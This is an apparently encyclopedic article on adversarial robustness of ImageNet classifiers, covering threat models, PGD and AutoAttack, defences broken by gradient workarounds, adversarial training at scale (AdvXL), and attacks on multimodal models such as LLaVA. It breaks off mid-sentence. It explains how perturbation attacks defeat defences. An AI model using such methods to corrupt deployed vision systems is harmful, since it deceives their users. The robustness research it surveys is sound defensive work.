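# The robustness gap of ImageNet classifiers and the limits of norm-bounded guarantees

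## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled examples. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label when someone slightly alters the picture to cause a mistake. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost no adversarial robustness. Since 2013, researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust, some by training them to withstand known attacks and others by proving mathematically that no attack below a certain size can succeed.

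### ImageNet and the discovery of adversarial examples

Much of this work uses small test sets, such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes). ImageNet is a harder test. The full database has about 14 million photographs, but in this field "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset that the organisers of an annual competition fixed in 2012. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object in question. The result has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels private, so robustness researchers usually test on the validation images. A manual check of 1,500 test images found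 only five labelling errors. Some classes are very similar, though. They include 120 breeds of dog, and mistaking one breed for another counts as an error just as mistaking a dog for a bus does.

Software usually crops each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before classification. Each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. A photograph is therefore a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the number of dimensions.

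Up to 2013 it seemed safe to assume that two nearly identical points would get the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by turning it into an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $m$ numbers, a classifier $f$ and some wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

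Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see and that made the network err. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". They also ran the search on AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and published altered photographs of various things, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

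They also found that many of the altered images fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different pictures, which made the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of one network. Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. So the images that cause errors are rare among those close to a photograph, and an attacker has to search for them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that simple linear classifiers share the fault, so it is not specific to deep networks.

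### Threat models and Lp balls

Whether a classifier is robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the network's design, its weights, the training method and data, any randomness used at test time, and whether the attacker can submit images and see the answers. Most work on ImageNet assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier completely. Athalye and colleagues also argue against capping the attacker's computing time, because a defence that only makes each attack take ten seconds instead of one adds no robustness.

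The other half of a threat model is the set of permitted changes. Write $\delta = x'-x$ for the difference between the altered image and the original. The usual ways to measure its size are the Lp norms:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L1 norm adds up all the changes, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Fix one of these norms and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and the Lp ball around $x$ is the set of all valid images within that distance:

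$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

The standard ImageNet budget is 4/255 in L-infinity. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each of the 150,528 values by up to four steps. A mid-grey value of 128, for example, can end up anywhere from 124 to 132. The attacker can change all the values at once, in any pattern.

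The norms can disagree about which changes are small. Shifting every value by 4/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.016, an L2 size of about 6.1 and an L1 size of about 2,361. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 size of only about 1.7. A common L2 budget on ImageNet is 3, which permits the white pixel and forbids the uniform shift; the L-infinity budget of 4/255 does the reverse. Researchers choose budgets small enough that no change inside the ball should alter the true label. The ball is therefore an approximation of the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and how good an approximation it is remains disputed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) itself describes robustness to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

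### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. True robustness, for a given ball, is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point of the ball. Nobody can measure this by testing every point. Even if the attacker must keep to whole brightness steps, each value has up to nine settings (four down, four up, and unchanged), so one ball holds up to $9^{150{,}528}$ images, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer.

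Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 780 of 1,000 test images, for a clean accuracy of 78%. For 400 of those 780, an attack then finds a point in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. Each such point proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. The attack fails on the other 380, which gives a measured robust accuracy of 38%. A better attack might break 50 more, but no attack can restore any of the 400, so 38% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

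Then somebody uses a proof method to show that, for 250 images, the same classifier gives the correct label at every point in the ball. Certified accuracy is 25%. This is a lower bound on true robustness, because no future attack can succeed on those 250 images unless the proof or its code has a bug, and a better proof method might certify more images. True robustness lies between 25% and 38%, and 130 images remain undecided. In this example, the robustness gap (clean minus robust accuracy) is 40 points, and the certification gap (robust minus certified accuracy) is 13 points.

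On small problems the two bounds can be nearly equal. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% robust accuracy and 32.24% proved, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. That leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Training this network specifically to be provable reduced its clean accuracy to 44.73%, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network on the same list. For networks trained without proofs in mind, the lower bound is often far below their true robust accuracy.

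### Defences that only hid their gradients

An upper bound is only as good as the attack behind it, and in the early years many attacks were bad without anyone noticing. The workhorse was, and in improved forms still is, projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each of the 150,528 values, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down. PGD moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls the result back into the ball wherever it has strayed outside, and repeats:

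$$x^{(k+1)}=P\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $P$ the pulling back. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD wanders about and finds nothing. The classifier then scores well on the test although adversarial examples still fill the ball.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on gradients that the attacker could not use. Some included a step with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many stages of computation in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers developed a way around each problem. They ran a step with no useful derivative normally going forward, then replaced it with a smooth approximation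 when computing the gradient backward. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. With these methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

Accuracy under attack fell to zero for both of the ImageNet defences in the group. One processed each image before classification, for instance by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean images, and its designers had reported more than 60% accuracy under attack. The other resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, over more random choices, as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over those choices was enough to defeat the defence. Only two defences in the study withstood the attacks. Both were based on adversarial training, in which the developers generate adversarial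 examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also published warning signs of hidden gradients, such as an attacker with less information beating one with more, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes failing. They warned that the signs might not catch every case. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers still went on to treat the list, mistakenly, as a sufficient test. Showing that a defence works is harder than discrediting it, because it requires ruling out every attack rather than finding one that succeeds.

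### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Badly tuned attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. To reduce this error, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. An image counts against the classifier if any one of the four attacks succeeds on it.

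Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps twice the size of the budget, halve the step whenever progress stalls, and restart from the best point found so far. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed because cross-entropy has a blind spot. A network picks its label by comparing raw scores, one per class. Multiply all the scores by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but the network's stated confidence rounds to 100% and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Their loss divides one difference of scores by another:

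$$\text{loss}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}},$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ the best score among all the other classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any common multiplier cancels. The difference can be enormous: one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0.00% against this one.

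The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified image instead of the worst one within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it serves as a check on defences that hide theirs. It tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, for up to 5,000 attempts per image. Croce and Hein aim both FAB and the PGD version with the new loss at nine chosen wrong classes in turn. They do this with FAB partly because computing a direction for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at each step takes too much time and memory.

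Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without random components had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. For an ImageNet model with 63.4% clean accuracy, the reported 33.38% at 4/255 fell to 27.6%. Square Attack alone would have left that model at 46.8%, which shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a later comparison of 102 attacks, puts AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD in the small group that consistently does best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but warns that seemingly minor differences in code can change the result a great deal.

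RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark and AutoAttack as its standard tool. For ImageNet, the organisers use a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images, since attacking all 50,000 would take too much computation. The L-infinity budget is 4/255 for every model, whatever its image resolution. The organisers admit only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, behave the same way on every run, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules closely match the three kinds of hidden gradient. They also exclude randomized classifiers that have proofs of robustness, a drawback that Croce and colleagues accept for the sake of reliable scores.

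AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 defence that met all the rules had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced it further, to 7.40%. The overestimate was detectable because a gradient-free attack had beaten the gradient-based ones by more than ten points. AutoAttack now prints a warning when that margin passes 0.2 points, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained.

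Robust accuracies measured outside this protocol can't be compared directly with those measured under it. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024. At a robust accuracy near 28%, the margin of error from sampling is nearly three points either way with 1,000 images and a little over one point with 5,000. Models on the leaderboard are all tested on the same 5,000 images, so a hard sample lowers all their scores. Scores also depend on the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports ImageNet scores from a shortened AutoAttack that are about half a point above the leaderboard's for the same models. That difference is larger than the 0.38 points between fourth and fifth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

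## How well do the best ImageNet classifiers hold up under attack?

In 2020 Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for a defended ImageNet classifier at the standard L-infinity budget of 4/255. By 2024 a much larger classifier had reached 71.0%. The classifiers behind this improvement rely on adversarial training, the method used by the only two defences that withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues.

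### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts them to make the loss small on the most damaging image inside the ball around each training image:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $D$ for the training set. The inner maximization is an attack, which developers approximate with a short run of PGD, and the outer minimization trains the weights.

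During training, the software attacks the network afresh for every batch of images. Suppose a colour value starts at 128, the budget lets it change by at most four brightness levels, and each attack step moves it by four. The gradient shows that a higher value would raise the loss, so the first step takes it to 132. The software then recomputes the gradient on the altered image. If a higher value would still raise the loss, the second step takes it to 136 and the projection brings it back to 132. If a lower value would now raise the loss, the second step returns it to 128. All 150,528 values move at the same time, and moving some of them changes which direction is harmful for the others, so an attack with several steps usually finds a more damaging image than an attack with one.

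When the attack ends, the software holds the altered images fixed, pairs them with their correct labels and takes an ordinary training step on the weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\,y\big),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change that the attack found and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. When the same photograph comes round again, the attack on it has to start over, because the weights have moved and the old change may no longer fool the network.

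Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and the weight update needs one more of each. Ordinary training uses one such pair per batch, while adversarial training with $K$ attack steps uses $K+1$, so training with three steps takes about four times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate of 3 to 30 times the training time of an ordinary network. Using fewer steps reduces the computation, but a weak attack underestimates the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause, and a network trained only against weak attacks may fail against stronger ones.

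### Robust accuracy on ImageNet since 2020

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects all 30 defended ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench's L-infinity ranking. They date from 2019 to 2024, with none from 2021. The table below combines some of these with figures that Wang and colleagues gathered from other teams, and with Wang and colleagues' own result for a classifier trained by a method they call AdvXL. All the robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255. The 2020 figure comes from a smaller test sample than the others.

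| Year | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Croce and Hein's test case | 63.4% | 27.6% | Croce and Hein |
| 2023 | RobArch-L | 73.5% | 48.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 53.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2024 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
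| 2024 | AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, and the robustness gap shrank from 35.8 points in the first row to 12.9 in the last. The 2023 classifiers are vision transformers and modern convolutional networks with roughly 90 to 200 million weights. Image size also matters. One ConvNeXt-L variant scored 57.7% on 224 by 224 pixel images and 59.4% on 320 by 320 pixel images, with no change to its training.

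The MeanSparse score, the highest of Bunzel's 30, may be an overestimate. MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists two MeanSparse classifiers whose AutoAttack scores of 75.28% and 72.08% fell to 73.10% and 68.94% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. The adapted attack bypasses the operation with the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used. A similar drop of two or three points on ImageNet would erase most or all of the lead over the plain Swin-L.

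AdvXL does not appear to be on the leaderboard, so RobustBench's ImageNet ranking understates the state of the art. AdvXL's robust accuracy is almost nine points above the highest among Bunzel's 30 listed classifiers, and its clean accuracy is 83.9%, compared with at most 81.48% for theirs. The results are not directly comparable, though, because 29 of the 30 used no training data beyond ImageNet, while AdvXL used more than a billion extra images. AdvXL's developers also measured its 71.0% robust accuracy themselves, although they followed RobustBench's procedure.

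### AdvXL

Before AdvXL, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had about 200 million weights. Wang and colleagues used AdvXL to train one with about a billion. They estimate that training it on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much computation as the previous best classifier. Their method reduced this to about 12 times. Training at this scale still takes thousands of processor-days.

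Splitting the training into a long stage that uses less compute per image and a short stage that uses more reduces the total compute. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each one as a unit, so smaller images take less work. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches and a 112 by 112 image has 49. In the default recipe, the first stage uses 112 by 112 images and a single attack step as large as the whole perturbation budget. The second stage uses 224 by 224 images and three attack steps.

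Wang and colleagues tested each part of this recipe on a small transformer, ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone. They scored these trials with a 20-step PGD attack, so the results are not comparable with AutoAttack scores. First-stage training on full-size images gave 54.5% robust accuracy, and shrinking the images gave 52.5% for a quarter of the computation. For the same saving, hiding three quarters of the patches at random gave 46.5% and keeping only one solid block of patches gave 49.3%. Shrinking presumably did better because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one doubled that stage's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the second stage, the network trained on shrunken images reached only 39.3%.

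Scaling up the data raised another problem, because web images come with captions and not with labels from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues solved it with a text encoder from the CLIP family. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. They kept the text encoder frozen and trained the image network to match each picture with its own caption among all the others in the batch. Write $v_i$ for the numbers that represent picture $i$ and $t_i$ for those of its caption, both scaled to length one. For a batch of $n$ pairs the loss is

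$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right).$$

The first term is small when the caption is closer to its own picture than to any other picture, and the second is small when the picture is closer to its own caption than to any other caption. Training also adjusts $\tau$, which sets how heavily the loss weighs near misses. The attack changes the pixels to make this matching fail, and the weight update then corrects it, as in training with labels.

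On ImageNet's 1.28 million images, moving from ViT-L/16 to the larger ViT-H/14 more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 54.7% to 54.9%. On ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. Adding ImageNet-21K to the training data of ViT-L/16 made the images more varied and raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%, even though the network processed no more images in total. With web data and much longer training, ViT-H/14 reached 68.2%. Wang and colleagues changed the network, the data and the length of training together in these last runs, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

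The training run that produced the 71.0% result departed from the default recipe. Its first stage used 84 by 84 pixel images and two attack steps. The network processed 5.12 billion images in that stage, equal to about four passes through DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web pictures. The second stage used 224 by 224 pixel images and three attack steps, and processed as many images as 30 passes through ImageNet would. A third, even shorter stage used 336 by 336 pixel images.

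Out of every 1,000 test images, the resulting classifier labels 839 correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 129 of those. Wang and colleagues report no sign of saturation as they added training images. There is some reason for caution, though, because moving from ViT-H/14 to the billion-weight ViT-g/14, trained in the same way, took 60% more computation but raised robust accuracy only from 69.8% to 71.0% and did not improve clean accuracy. They say larger networks need more data to show a benefit, so a larger training set might have widened the gap between the two, but they did not test this.

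### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually compare them with earlier robust classifiers, which hides how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel looked up the accuracy that networks of the same design reach with ordinary training. The 30 ImageNet classifiers average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averages 8.52 points below that of the matched ordinary networks, with differences ranging from 20.51 points below to 0.39 points above.

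The matching is imperfect. For several designs, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, although newer recipes do better. Bunzel also matched modified designs to the nearest standard one. The older baselines make the loss look smaller than it would against well-trained modern networks, and may also explain why one classifier did better than its baseline. The average loss is 17.88 points when measured against the best ordinary classifier on a public list, which labels 91.0% of the test images correctly.

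The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust classifiers published in 2020 averaged 60.25%, 30 points below that year's best ordinary classifier, while those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, less than 14 points below. AdvXL's 83.9% is about seven points below the best ordinary result and slightly above the median of the ordinary classifiers on the list, 82.6%. Bunzel's comparison includes no ordinary classifier with the same architecture, so the amount of clean accuracy AdvXL gave up for robustness is unknown.

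Bunzel's averages allow a rough estimate of when robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy. The matched ordinary networks average about 81.6% clean accuracy. If they get every attacked image wrong, which is close to what happens at these budgets, and all errors count equally, the average robust classifier makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of its images have been attacked. For a user who expects fewer attacks, the robust classifier is worth using only if errors under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones, which may well be true for a security camera and is less likely for a photo album.

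### CIFAR-10 and larger budgets

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 73.71%, from a classifier published in 2024 that has 93.68% clean accuracy. This is higher than AdvXL's ImageNet figure, even though the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is twice as large. The comparison favours CIFAR-10 in one respect, because its classifiers choose among ten labels instead of 1,000. A leading adversarially trained classifier from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. As on ImageNet, extra data accompanied much of the progress, and the current leader was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

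ImageNet classifiers lose much of their robustness at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, tested five robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench and one undefended network at this budget. Their new attack, also called SDM, addresses a weakness of PGD. PGD usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability that the network gives the correct label, and lowering that probability does not guarantee an error. In one of their examples with ten labels, an altered image left the correct label at 30.25% and the strongest wrong label at 20.24%, so the network was still right. Another altered version of the same image had a lower loss, with the correct label at 34.74%, but the network was wrong because one wrong label rose to 57.45%. SDM first lowers the probability of the correct label and then, in later stages, pushes down the lesser labels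 so that the probability collects on a single wrong one.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SDM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 30.56% |
| Swin-L | 78.62% | 29.69% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.44% | 23.71% |
| XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 19.17% |
| ViT-B | 68.38% | 7.73% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (undefended) | 51.24% | 0.75% |

Wang and colleagues list the same ConvNeXt-L at 58.5% for 4/255, so doubling the budget roughly halved its score. The change of attack explains little of this drop. Liu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the Swin-L and got 29.48%, almost the same as with SDM, but it took 111.92 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.12 for SDM. AutoAttack's long running time is one reason why published results at non-standard budgets are scarce.

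RobustBench ranks these classifiers at 4/255, and a network trained against larger changes would probably do better at 8/255. Some decline with distance is unavoidable, since every ball contains all the smaller balls around the same image. The decline was steep in another of Liu and colleagues' tests, on a CIFAR-10 network that they trained at 8/255. Under SDM, the network kept 66.8% accuracy at 4/255, 41.2% at 8/255, 19.8% at 12/255, 7.4% at 16/255 and almost none at 24/255. A robust accuracy therefore holds only for the budget at which it was measured, and the ImageNet figures in the first table give no assurance at twice the distance.

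### Robust encoders inside multimodal models

Image networks are increasingly used as parts of larger systems. A multimodal language model such as LLaVA answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder, often CLIP's image network, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small projection layer converts these into input for a language model. An attacker who alters the picture slightly can corrupt the model's answer.

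Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replaced the encoder in LLaVA with various robust ones and trained the rest of the system around each. They attacked with the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, changing the pixels to make the correct caption or answer as unlikely as possible. A stronger version of the attack uses several correct captions in turn, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images on which the first round failed. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with those that people wrote. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 100.

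| Vision encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14, first stage only | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

FARE is a CLIP encoder trained adversarially while keeping its output close to the original's, so that it can replace the original in existing systems. It helps a good deal against the ordinary attack but much less against the stronger one. The ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet is a robust classifier, but it does worse than FARE in every column. Adversarial training on 1,000-class classification evidently doesn't teach a network enough about the rest of an image to write a caption.

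AdvXL's encoders do far better, and the version without the ImageNet stage does best. Across two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, the mid-sized ViT-L encoder from AdvXL's first stage beat the billion-weight ViT-g/14, which had gone through all the stages. Under the stronger attack, it averaged 41.57 against 34.39 on captions and 25.92% against 22.40% on questions. The ImageNet training that produced the 71.0% seems to have made the network better at classifying ImageNet but somewhat less useful in general. Malik and colleagues credit the captions for AdvXL's advantage, and a check they ran before building the full systems supports this. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's output to CLIP's and attacked the result on standard classification tests at 1/255. The AdvXL encoders kept much more of CLIP's ability than encoders trained on ImageNet alone.

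Adversarial training of the system worked only with a robust encoder. With the undefended CLIP encoder, it reduced the average caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still brought the score to zero. With the ViT-L encoder from AdvXL's first stage, adversarially training only the projection and the language model raised the caption score under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. The caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 96.1 to 92.1. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder, the caption score under the stronger attack dropped to 35.1.

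Like robust accuracies on ImageNet, these scores are upper bounds, but looser ones. There is no equivalent of AutoAttack for systems that produce text, and each score comes from 500 pictures. Even so, the best encoder in the table loses more than half its caption score at 8/255. Malik and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes little compute, adding random noise to each picture before an undefended system processes it. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust systems, even when the attack averaged its gradient over many noisy copies. It failed against attackers who knew the whole defence and adapted fully to it, so they recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

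## Why has the gap not closed?

Even AdvXL's best classifier is 12.9 points less accurate when AutoAttack alters the photographs. People can usually still recognize what the altered photographs show, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust ought to be possible. Researchers disagree about why nobody has trained one. Some blame a shortage of training data, some think the networks are too small, and others argue that robustness and accuracy conflict. There is also evidence that the test sets a target no classifier can reach. Several of these explanations may be partly true, but most of the experiments behind them used images far smaller than ImageNet's.

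### Too little training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) supports the claim in its title with an example simple enough to solve. Two classes, +1 and −1, have their centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of $d$ numbers of typical size 1. Each data point is the centre of its class plus random noise in every coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions it can be much larger than the signal in any one coordinate.

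A single labelled point is still enough for ordinary classification with at most 1% error. Multiplying the point $x$ by its label $y$ gives the weights $w=yx$, and the sign of $w\cdot x'$ classifies a new point $x'$. Each coordinate is almost useless on its own, but the small agreements between $w$ and $x'$ add up over $d$ coordinates while most of the noise cancels.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ can undo this by moving every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The weights learned from one point are mostly noise, and they are large, so the damage adds up to roughly $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$, compared with a signal of roughly $d$. Averaging over more labelled points shrinks the noise in the weights and with it the attacker's leverage. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of points $n$ needed for robust classification satisfies

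$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\le c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower bound holds for every learning method, so a cleverer algorithm cannot get around it. At a fixed budget, the extra data needed grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture.

Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number of extra training points needed for robustness depends on the data, so the result for two clouds of noise may not carry over to real photographs. In their second example, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more points to be robust, but rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 before classifying removes both the attack and the need for extra points. This may explain why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, was easy to defend. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially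 trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but it reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a harsher case. All but one of the coordinates are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of these values. The last coordinate also gives the label, but its value is tiny. A classifier that reads only this coordinate is always right until an attacker sets it to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which it can do only by seeing the patterns. For 1,000 training points, the construction uses 16 random coordinates, which make 65,536 patterns, so the training set covers at most about 1.5% of them. On average, no learning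 method reaches 51% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

In Prach and Lampert's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robustness rose reliably as they added training images. They also projected the images onto directions that hold only a tiny part of the variation in the data. Ordinary networks still classified these projections well, but a small perturbation can overwhelm signals this weak, so a robust classifier cannot use them. Prach and Lampert used provably smooth networks and an L2 budget of 36/255, so their results are weak evidence about AutoAttack scores on large photographs.

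The evidence from ImageNet is thinner and more mixed. Wang and colleagues gained only 1.4 points of robust accuracy from about ten times as many distinct training images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which keeps pictures from only some of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy under attack was 50 points lower on test images than on training images for CIFAR-10, but only 8 points lower for Restricted ImageNet. The Restricted ImageNet test was much easier, however, because its attack budget was 0.005, about a third of the usual 4/255. For changes outside Lp balls, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, associate ten times more data with an average reduction of only 3.2% in attack success, compared with 13.4%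 for ten times more weights.

### Networks that are too small

A network may also need more weights to be robust than it needs to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result of this kind about the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot jump from one answer to another within a short distance. For $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions and a network with $p$ weights, any network that fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

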